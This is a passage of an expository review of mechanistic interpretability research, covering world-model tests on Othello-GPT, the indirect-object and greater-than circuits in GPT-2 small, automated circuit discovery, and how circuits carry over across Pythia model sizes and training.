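In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network's predictions are consistent with a single underlying world, without examining its activations. They argue that a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. For example, a version of Connect Four could have seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, and be played until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move over 99% of the time with no information about the board.

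Vafa and colleagues' compression test uses two different openings that lead to the same board. Since the same moves are legal after both, the network should accept the same continuations, where accepting a move means giving it a probability above 1%. The distinction test uses two different boards and checks whether the network can tell which continuations are legal on one but not on the other. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes. Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of the network's moves with other legal ones and checked whether it could finish the game legally.

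| Othello-GPT version | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with 10% of moves replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

The Othello model trained on synthetic games, which most of the interpretability work uses, passed the tests almost perfectly. This is some of the best evidence that its board representation is coherent. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) summarises work of this kind as showing that generative models fail to learn the true world model, a summary that is too sweeping for Othello.

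The championship version clearly failed, though parts of the test are unfair. It learned to predict good moves, so it may give a legal but terrible move a probability below 1%. Its predictions may also reasonably differ between two openings if they suggest players of different strength. Neither problem explains its failure in the last column, where the network only had to keep producing a legal move.

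The cause of the failure is less clear, because the championship version had about 180 times fewer training games and those games were less varied. A second experiment by Vafa and colleagues, on taxi routes in Manhattan, suggests that variety matters. A transformer trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest paths scored about as badly as one trained on 2.9 million exact shortest paths. One trained on 91 million random walks did much better at telling locations apart, though it still failed half the compression tests.

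The Manhattan networks also show that a probe's accuracy can be misleading. A linear probe could read the current intersection from all three with over 90% accuracy. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the turns with random legal ones, only 8% of the routes from the shortest-path network stayed valid. The street map they reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained physically impossible streets.

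The scores depend heavily on the threshold for accepting a move. For the random-walk network, lowering the threshold from 10% to one in a million raised the compression score from 0.16 to 0.99 but reduced distinction recall from 1.00 to 0.11. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* proposes searching for adversarial sequences instead, which avoids choosing a threshold.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learn the layout of the board, and they reported high similarity between the models' board features. But this comparison aligns the models with one another and not with the true board, so a shared mistake would also count as agreement. The models did poorly at predicting two moves ahead. The experiment does show that the result is not specific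 to one architecture. It is weaker evidence about what these models learn from ordinary text, because Yuan and Søgaard trained them on Othello games.

### What counts as a world model

Part of the dispute is over what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* (2026) adopts a working definition that it says recent research has converged on, in which a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produces the data. Othello-GPT's board representation meets this definition whether a short algorithm or many local rules produce it. In reinforcement learning, the term usually means something stronger, an explicit model that predicts how the state will change. The Othello experiments do not show that Othello-GPT has such a model. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li and colleagues also required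 the representation to be simple, interpretable and controllable. The "mine" and "yours" directions met those conditions better than the original nonlinear probes did.

*MetaOthello* makes the task harder by mixing games with different rules, so the same moves can lead to different boards. A network has to represent which rules apply as well as where the discs are, which is a little closer to what a language model has to do when processing text from many sources.

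Others have drawn much broader conclusions. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that the Othello work supports the view that "LLMs build world models", and linked this to a qualified form of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network acquired a board representation and uses it to predict moves, but argues that calling this a world model does not justify attributing wider abilities to the network. This seems right, because an Othello board has only 64 squares and exact rules, and the network had 20 million games to learn from.

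### From Othello to chess and language

Karvonen (2024), an independent researcher, extended the work to chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. He trained a model to predict the next character in records of real games. Linear probes could read the board from its activations, and editing that representation changed the model's moves. The model also estimated the players' skill, which helps to predict their next moves. Adding a direction for skill to its activations raised its win rate by a factor of up to 2.6.

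This shows that a network can learn a usable board representation from real games, so the championship version's failure may not be typical of models trained on human data. But probes and edits are easier tests than compression and distinction, and a chess model could pass the probe and edit tests but fail the other two.

The idea of linear representation has spread more widely than the claim about world models. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of geographic space and calendar time in Llama-2. It also reports that Dong and colleagues (2025) found that activations at a prompt encode general properties of the whole upcoming answer. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar claim about spatial relations. Nanda and colleagues cite earlier work by Burns and colleagues, who found directions for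 truthfulness, and by Kenneth Li, who used such directions to steer language models towards true answers.

A representation of truth is harder to identify than one of an Othello board, because a researcher can calculate the colour of every disc but has to choose examples of true and false statements by hand. A direction in the model's activations that separates these examples might track how common or plausible a statement is, rather than whether it is true. Steering along that direction shows that it affects the model's answers, but not which of these properties it represents.

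The linear representation hypothesis is also hard to refute. When a linear probe fails, the researcher may have chosen the wrong feature, as happened with "black" and "white". Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the more natural quantity for calculating gravity. To cover numbers represented on a circle, the hypothesis has to be adjusted again to allow two directions instead of one. It did lead Olah to the right prediction about Othello-GPT, but it works better as a guide for finding features than as a law.

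A linear map of place names is also weaker evidence for a world model than Othello-GPT's board representation, because Llama-2 could store the location of Paris once and look it up whenever the name appears. Othello-GPT has to compute a new board state after every move, which is closer to following events in a story.

Vafa and colleagues tested this kind of tracking in eight language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, its judgments after reading each set usually differed on at least one further statement, and its compression score was 0.21. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53. The test is strict, since one inconsistent answer out of five counts as a failure. Much stronger models have also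 replaced all eight since 2024. Still, the results show that a language model can solve such puzzles without the consistency that the synthetic Othello-GPT achieved on its board.

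## Circuits found in GPT-2 small

Researchers knew from the rules of Othello what Othello-GPT had to keep track of. Ordinary text has no such rules, so researchers who study language models usually pick one narrow behaviour with an obvious right answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task, which the paper calls indirect object identification (IOI), is to predict "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. The paper explains how GPT-2 small does this with a circuit of 26 attention heads.

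The model's score is its logit difference, the logit for the right name ("Mary") minus the logit for the wrong one ("John"). This averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, enough to make the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Its average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words such as "the" and "them". Those words don't affect the logit difference, and neither does anything that raises both names' logits equally.

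Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small solves the task in roughly three steps, by listing the names so far, removing any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

Ordinary activation patching can show that a head matters, but not which later component uses its output, because everything after the head changes too. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one connection at a time. To find out whether head A directly influences head B:

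1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". Save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, taking A's output from the three-name version and holding every other head at its original output. Record what B now receives.
3. Run the original sentence once more, give B the recorded input and let everything after B respond. If the logit difference drops a lot, the connection matters.

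The researchers started at the logits and worked backwards. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) directly raised the logit difference. These "name movers" gave the indirect object 59% of their attention on average, and they copy whatever name they attend to. When the researchers calculated what each of these heads would write after attending to a name, that name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

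A name mover would copy "John" just as readily, so something must direct it to "Mary". An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a vector at its current position, the query, with vectors at earlier positions. By path patching into the name movers' queries at "to", Wang and colleagues found four earlier heads, which they called S-inhibition heads (S for subject). They then patched into the information that those heads copy and found heads acting at the second "John", and continued in this way back to the start of the sentence.

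| Class | Heads | Acts at | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | Records that the word before "went" was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | Finds the first "John" and passes on its position |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Finds "went" using that record, and also passes on where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | Copies this information and turns the name movers away from the first "John" |
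| Name mover | 3 | "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | Attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | Contributes little until someone removes the name movers |

Two of these classes behave unexpectedly. Induction heads normally predict the word that followed the current word when it last appeared, which here would be "went", but in this circuit they help to locate the repeated name. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this stops the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

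### One patch in numbers

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers' attention away from the name "John", or away from the position where "John" first appeared. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on a different sentence. The sentences below illustrate the six combinations they tested.

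| Sentence supplying the S-inhibition outputs | Place to avoid | Name to avoid | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John…, John gave | second name | John | 3.55 |
| When Anna and Paul…, Paul gave | second name | unrelated | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary…, Mary gave | second name | Mary | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary…, John gave | first name | John | −0.99 |
| When Paul and Anna…, Paul gave | first name | unrelated | −1.96 |
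| When Mary and John…, Mary gave | first name | Mary | −3.16 |

In the last row, the input is still "John gave", but the outputs of the four heads are replaced with those they would produce for "Mary gave". The name movers then attend to "John", and the logit difference falls by 6.71. Changing the input itself to "Mary gave" would make "John" the right answer and lower the difference from 3.55 to about −3.55, a fall of 7.1. Replacing the outputs of four of the 144 heads therefore reproduces about 95% of the effect of changing the word.

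The place matters more than the name. Reversing only the place makes the model prefer the wrong name, while reversing only the name halves the logit difference. The two effects nearly add up. Counting each signal as +1 when it is original, −1 when it is reversed and 0 when the name is unrelated, Wang and colleagues fitted:

```
logit difference ≈ 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name
```

With the place reversed and the name left alone, this gives −1.32; the measured value was −0.99. Across the six cases, the average error was 7% of the original difference.

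### Backup heads and three tests of the circuit

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads changed their behaviour and did most of the copying.

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that repeats parts of the study on eight prompts, shows this for a single head. Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) directly contributes 2.99 to a logit difference of 3.55. Setting its output at the last word to zero should therefore leave a difference of 0.57, but it leaves 2.92. One negative name mover becomes less negative, which adds about 1, and a backup head adds about 0.8. A researcher who judged head 9.9 by this ablation alone would conclude that it contributes 0.63, about a fifth of its direct contribution.

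It is unclear why the model has backups. Wang and colleagues suggest the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors spare capacity, but they did not test this.

Because of the backups, a circuit can perform well and still leave out parts that the model uses, so Wang and colleagues applied three tests. To run the circuit, they kept all the MLP layers and replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average over three-name sentences from the same template.

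**Faithfulness** measures whether the circuit performs as well as the model. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's performance. But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1, so a high faithfulness score does not show that a circuit is the fuller explanation.

**Completeness** means that the circuit and the model still match after the same heads are removed from both. If the model has two parallel routes to the answer and the circuit contains only one, removing that route will stop the circuit but not the model. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Removing random subsets or whole classes produced small gaps between the circuit and the model, but a search for the worst subsets found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.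 The circuit is therefore incomplete, but the worst subsets mixed heads from several classes and suggested no obvious missing part.

**Minimality** means that every head in the circuit contributes. Every head passed this test, though some only narrowly. With three of the four S-inhibition heads already removed, removing the last one, 7.9, lowered the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24. Removing one backup head lowered it by at most 0.04, from 0.45 to 0.41, which is about 1% of the model's score.

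If GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before John hands over the milk, so that both names occur twice. The model rated the subject (John) as more likely than the correct name (Mary) in 23% of such passages, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

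### The greater-than circuit

The MLP layers play a small part in the account of IOI, a task that mostly involves moving a name from one place to another. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied a task that needs more calculation. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. Its score is the total probability of valid two-digit endings minus that of invalid ones, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%.

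Path patching, again applied backwards from the logits, identified seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 that attend to "32" and copy it to the end of the sentence. MLP layers 8 to 11 then use it to make larger numbers more likely. Layers 9 and 10 raise the logits for years above 32, while layer 11 raises them for roughly the first 50 of those years, which limits the predicted length of the war. Two of the seven heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are induction heads in the IOI circuit, so the model uses some of the same parts for both tasks.

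To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave its connections the real year and the rest of the model a sentence with the year 1701, which should make the model favour nearly every ending. The score was 72.7%, nearly 90% of the original score. When they gave only the circuit the year 1701, the score fell to −36.6%. The circuit is therefore necessary and mostly sufficient on these sentences.

The researchers had to design the task to fit the tokenizer. They left out common years such as 1700 because the tokenizer treats each one as a single token, so the model would never receive "17" followed by "00". Circuit research typically requires sentences that suit the method as well as the model.

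### Automating the search

Both studies took a lot of manual work. Arthur Conmy, who worked on the IOI study, then led *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the ACDC algorithm. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small when each head has separate inputs that determine where it attends and what it copies.

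The researcher supplies pairs of prompts, one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. It replaces the information passing along each edge with the corresponding information from the corrupted prompt. If the model's output probabilities change by less than a chosen threshold, it deletes the edge permanently. The edges that remain are the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

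ACDC finds which components matter, but someone still has to work out what they do. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* claims that ACDC recovers "most of" a circuit that people had found by hand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, says that ACDC rediscovered complete circuits for IOI and greater-than, which the original paper does not claim.

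Results from newer algorithms are also hard to check. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit with six discovery algorithms, compares the heads each one finds with Wang and colleagues' list, because IOI is the most-replicated task in this literature. The list is now treated as the correct answer even though it failed its own hardest completeness test, so an algorithm that found the missing parts would score lower for including them.

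### What later work did to confidence in circuits

The IOI sentences all follow a few patterns, so a circuit that works on them may fail on other inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who showed that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on harmless inputs. It also cites Miller and colleagues (2024), who found that faithfulness scores depend on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model, and that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs. Wang and colleagues' 87% is an average, so it may hide such failures.

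Researchers disagree on how well GPT-2 small performs the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) says that the model does not solve IOI. In its tests, the model ranked the right name first 13% of the time and above the subject 57% of the time. Counting only the top prediction makes the model look worse, since that prediction is sometimes "the". But the 57% measures the same thing as Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, so the prompts or the code must differ. In the TransformerLens notebook, the right name came out ahead on all eight prompts, so the 57% looks like the outlier.

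Makou and colleagues tested whether repeated searches find the same circuit. They gave models a copying task with random words, in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", and should predict "D". They sorted the words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control set drawn from all the bands. They ran ACDC three times on each of the five sets in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

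The circuits for rare and common words differed, but circuits from two runs on fresh samples from the same frequency band also differed considerably. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared only about 39% of their combined edges, compared with 37% for circuits from different bands.

These differences hardly affected what the circuits did. Each circuit was about equally accurate on its own sample and on another from the same band. Edges that ACDC selected for only one set of words helped 81 to 97% as much on the other sets as on that one. In the four larger models, the edges found for at least three of the five sets accounted for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Makou and colleagues conclude that the model has many interchangeable routes and that ACDC picks a somewhat arbitrary selection of them. As a check, they trained small transformers to use two different rules,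 and the same tests detected the difference.

Their results also depended heavily on the ablation method. In the largest model, they added the edges selected for only one set of words to the core shared by all five sets. Accuracy rose by 76 percentage points when they ablated the remaining edges with activations from a corrupted prompt, by 14 points with average activations and by less than 1 point with zeros.

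A circuit's score also depends on whether the researcher keeps only the selected connections or every outgoing connection of the selected components. Keeping every outgoing connection raised the shared core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. Wang and colleagues kept or removed whole heads, so their 87% comes from the more lenient test. Hanna and colleagues kept only specified connections, which makes their score of nearly 90% more impressive.

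*Explanation Multiplicity*, published two months later, is less reassuring. It studied one task in GPT-2 small and varied the analyst's choices, using only options from published implementations. The circuits were more alike than random circuits of the same size, with an instability score of 0.27 against 0.42. But their agreement in function was close to chance, at 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper explicitly rejects the idea that its circuits are one mechanism in different forms.

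Both papers may be right, because Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the words, while *Explanation Multiplicity* varied the method. They also used different models. Either way, a single run of a discovery algorithm does not identify *the* circuit for a task. Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. (Researchers have also found several valid explanations of the same toy network.)

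The IOI study provides stronger evidence than a single automated run, because Wang and colleagues checked the main classes of heads in several ways. For the name movers, the attention patterns, the copying test and path patching all indicate the same role. The broad account of how the model avoids the repeated name is therefore better supported than the exact list of 26 heads.

### Why GPT-2 small, and how it differs from current models

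GPT-2 small can do a few interesting tasks and is small enough to analyze in detail. Hanna and colleagues call its size ideal for low-level study, especially with methods that need a lot of computation. In *CircuitKIT*'s validation, it was the only size at which all six algorithms fit comfortably in memory. The main TransformerLens demonstration also uses GPT-2 small.

Earlier results led to more work on the same model and tasks. *IBCircuit* (2026), which proposes another discovery method, chose GPT-2 as a "classical model" for studying circuits and reused IOI and greater-than to compare its results with previous ones. This is sensible for each new paper, but it means that researchers have validated many methods on the same two tasks in the same model.

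GPT-2 small dates from 2019. OpenAI trained it on about 40 gigabytes of text (roughly 10 billion tokens) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens, and developers now train large models on many trillions, including far more computer code and text written by other models.

Current models still use GPT-2's basic design of blocks, attention heads and a residual stream, but some of the details that changed could affect these circuits. GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position to the residual stream, and the duplicate token heads may copy it. Many current models instead use rotary embeddings, which apply position information only when a head compares a query with earlier tokens. Those models would have to pass on the position of the first "John" in some other way.

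GPT-2 small also uses the same table to read tokens in and to predict them. The TransformerLens notebook suggests that this may be why the first MLP layer matters so much, and that the layer may act as an extension of the embedding. In the IOI study, removing that layer alone reversed the model's preference between the two names. A researcher could easily mistake such a quirk for a general fact about transformers, some of which, such as mixture-of-experts models, differ from GPT-2 small even more.

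GPT-2 small differs from current models most in its training. It only learned to continue text. Developers train current models further to follow instructions, hold conversations and refuse some requests, and use reinforcement learning to teach many of them to reason at length before answering. The IOI circuit explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in a single forward pass. Researchers cannot use GPT-2 small to study how a model refuses a harmful request or corrects a mistake in its own reasoning, because nobody trained it to do either.

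## Comparing mechanisms across model sizes with Pythia and larger models

GPT-2 small differs from current models in size, architecture and training. If a researcher looks for one of its circuits in a newer model and does not find it, any of the three could be the reason. To isolate the effect of size, researchers need models that are alike in almost everything else. EleutherAI built the Pythia suite for this purpose.

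### How Pythia isolates size

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a suite of language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained every model on about 300 billion tokens of mostly English text in the same order. It saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights) for each model: one before training, ten during the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps up to the last, step 143,000. A researcher can therefore load the 160-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter models at the point where both had been trained on exactly the same 20 billion tokens. EleutherAI also trained a second copy of the suite on the same text collection with near-duplicates removed.

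Earlier model families did not allow controlled comparisons across sizes. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, but with only one checkpoint each and without the training data, and the GPT-Neo models were trained on slightly different data in different orders. Biderman and colleagues gave all the Pythia models the same basic design, even where they expected it to hurt the smaller ones. The 160-million-parameter model has the same width and number of blocks and heads as GPT-2 small, so it is a natural place to look for GPT-2 small's circuits.

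Comparisons across Pythia sizes are imperfectly controlled because depth and width do not grow together. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers, while the 1-billion-parameter model has 16, each twice as wide. A difference between these two could come from their shape or their size.

A newcomer can study Pythia cheaply on a laptop because the company Stability AI donated the computing time needed to train it. Training one model of each size took 136,070 GPU-hours on A100s, more than half of them for the largest model. EleutherAI trained two copies of the suite and then retrained both with better-controlled settings, for a total of 544,280 GPU-hours. Biderman and colleagues decided against repeating the runs from different random starting points, because using 25 starting points would have cost about $10 million. At a similar rate, the training they did comes to roughly $1 million.

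One experiment in the Pythia paper shows how studying only small models can lead to a wrong conclusion. It tested whether models multiply more accurately when a number is common in the training data. With four solved examples in the prompt, the 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 76 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the rarest tenth. The gap was 66 points for the 2.8-billion model, 13 for the 1-billion model and 9 for the 160-million model. The smaller models rarely multiplied correctly, so someone who studied only those would have concluded that frequency hardly matters.

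### Induction heads from two layers to 13 billion parameters

The induction circuit, which continues repeated text, was the first mechanism that researchers followed across a wide range of sizes. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested for it with repeated random tokens, so that a model could not succeed by knowing which words usually go together. Take this sequence:

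| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | fox | lamp | nine | rope | fox | lamp | nine |
| Preceding token, copied in by an earlier head | – | fox | lamp | nine | rope | fox | lamp |

At position 7 the current token is "nine". The induction head matches it to "nine" in the bottom row at position 4, attends there and raises the logit for "rope". Olsson and colleagues call a head an induction head if, on random tokens, it both attends to the right place and raises the logit of the token there.

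This definition describes what a head does but not its mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head at position 7 finds the previous "nine" and copies its position, 3. The induction head then shifts this by one to reach position 4. This mechanism needs position vectors in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has but Olsson and colleagues' own models lack. Two models can therefore both have induction heads by this definition but use different circuits.

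Olsson and colleagues studied whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-step induction circuit, showed neither change.

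The jump also made some predictions worse, in a way that fits the explanation. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the jump, the models were worse at predicting "Potter" there because they predicted "Dursley" again.

To test whether the link was more than a coincidence in timing, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could match on a blend of the current and the preceding token, which lets a single layer do induction. The one-layer model then showed the jump, and the two-layer model showed it earlier than before. The researchers also removed heads one at a time from small trained models. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads.

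They had no such ablations for their larger models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and at most 15 checkpoints of each. Their own rating of the evidence reflects this:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
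| They do most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The 13-billion-parameter model does have heads that pass the random-token test, and some of them do more than copy. One attends to the matching word in an earlier sentence in another language. Another puts about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in a made-up classification task. But these are a few selected heads. Larger models have more heads, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of multi-step circuit could form in the same window of training and account for more of the in-context learning. The existence of induction heads in models of this size is well established, but the claim that they account for most of the in-context learning there is still mainly an extrapolation from small models.

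### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used Pythia to follow whole circuits. They chose four tasks that even small models can do:

- indirect object identification (IOI), the two-name task that Wang and colleagues had traced in GPT-2 small
- greater-than, completing a span of years with a later year
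- gendered pronouns, such as continuing "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he"
- subject–verb agreement, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are"

They tested behaviour in models with up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion. Patching every connection at every checkpoint would have taken too long, so they used a version of attribution patching. They then kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

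Models of different sizes learned each task after similar amounts of text, and beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster. On IOI, the models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million, while those with 410 million to 2.8 billion learned fastest. The heads that the tasks depend on also appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and name mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

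Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 (layer 4, head 6) became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the logit of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost this behaviour late in training while a head in the last layer acquired it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

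Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. For each step of the IOI circuit, they cut the connections from the expected heads and compared the damage with the damage from cutting every connection that could have supplied that step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the damage, and for more than 70% at the final step. These shares were stable over training. The Pythia models therefore solve the task in much the same way as GPT-2 small. Like GPT-2 small, they pass on the repeated name's position, although they use rotary embeddings and so have no position vectors to copy.

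The details of the circuits vary more between models. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models' circuits do. The Pythia heads that correspond to GPT-2 small's negative name movers lower the logit of the wrong name, which helps the model choose the right one. Circuit size also correlates with model size, at 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

This is the best direct evidence that a circuit carries over between sizes, but it is biased towards agreement because the researchers knew from GPT-2 small which kinds of head to expect and measured how much those mattered. With a share of just over 50%, there could be another route that nobody was looking for. The reported changes in circuit membership are also hard to interpret, because Makou and colleagues later found that repeated searches of a single Pythia model can return quite different circuits.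 The scores for individual heads such as 4.6 are more reliable because they directly measure what a head does.

Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple and that all their models come from one family. Several algorithms may solve a harder task, and models of different sizes might then learn different ones.

### Five ways for two heads to correspond

If head 4.6 does a job in one model and head 9.9 does it in another, it is not obvious whether the two models share a mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates five kinds of correspondence:

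| Axis | Two components correspond if they |
|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job |
| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | sit at a similar depth |
| Relational | connect to other components in the same way |
| Configurational | occupy a similar region or shape in the space of weights or activations |

Trott treats a match on the functional axis as the minimum and says matches on the other axes add confidence. The IOI circuits in Pythia match in function, in timing and in how their heads connect. Induction heads also match on several axes. They appear in many models at similar times, usually at similar relative depths, and always together with a head that copies the preceding token. But Trott notes that researchers still disagree about how directly these heads contribute to in-context learning.

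He tested two of the axes on heads that attend to the preceding token, which supply the bottom row in the induction example above. By then Oskar van der Wal, one of Pythia's makers, and his colleagues had released repeated runs of the smaller models, which the original project had ruled out as too expensive. Trott used nine random starting points for each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He ran 16 checkpoints of each model on ten English stories, all on a 2022 Mac laptop. For each head, he averaged the share of attention that each token gives to the one before it:

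```
score = average over tokens i = 2 … n of (attention from token i to token i − 1)
```

Trott then followed the highest-scoring head in each network. In all four sizes, the score began to rise between about 500 and 2,000 training steps, or 1 to 4 billion tokens. In larger models, it rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak. The heads' depth was much less predictable than their timing. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 from some starting points and in layer 4 from others.

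The curves for two runs of the same model size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for different sizes averaged 0.95. Any two curves that stay flat and then rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly, so these figures are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear. The shared starting time is more informative, especially because Olsson and colleagues found a similar window in models from a different laboratory trained on different data. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so his results do not show that the models use them in the same way.

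A statement such as "head 4.6 is a name mover" applies to one network at one stage of training. Findings about what kinds of head form, how they connect and roughly when they appear are more likely to hold elsewhere.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) studied how DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, a much larger model than any in Pythia, answers multiple-choice questions. If the question is about the capital of France and Paris is option B, the model has to retrieve "Paris" and also match it to the letter "B".

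The standard tools of logit attribution, attention pattern analysis and activation patching worked at this size, and together they identified a small set of heads and MLP layers that produce the answer. Some of these were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right option and copy it. The researchers could compress the vectors that these heads use into far fewer dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. The compressed vectors seemed to represent an option's place in the list, such as "second item".

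On ordinary questions, though, B is always the second option, so a head that tracks position behaves the same as one that tracks the letter. To separate the two, Lieberum and colleagues replaced the labels with random ones, and list position then only partly explained the heads' behaviour. The methods carried over to a model over 500 times larger than GPT-2 small but did not fully explain even this narrow skill. The study also provides little evidence about whether findings carry over from small models to large ones, because it did not start from a circuit already found in a small model.

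### Algorithmic cores

If heads swap roles and circuits differ in detail, it may be better to compare something other than heads. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for an "algorithmic core", a small set of directions in a layer's activations that carry everything the model needs for a task. Schiffman, of the New York Genome Center, did the study alone and without external funding.

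A useful direction has to meet two conditions. The activations must vary along it from prompt to prompt, and changing them along it must change the output. Schiffman puts the activations, minus their average, in a matrix *H* with one row per prompt. A second matrix, *J*, records how sensitive the output is to each activation on each prompt. He then computes:

```
M = H Jᵀ
```

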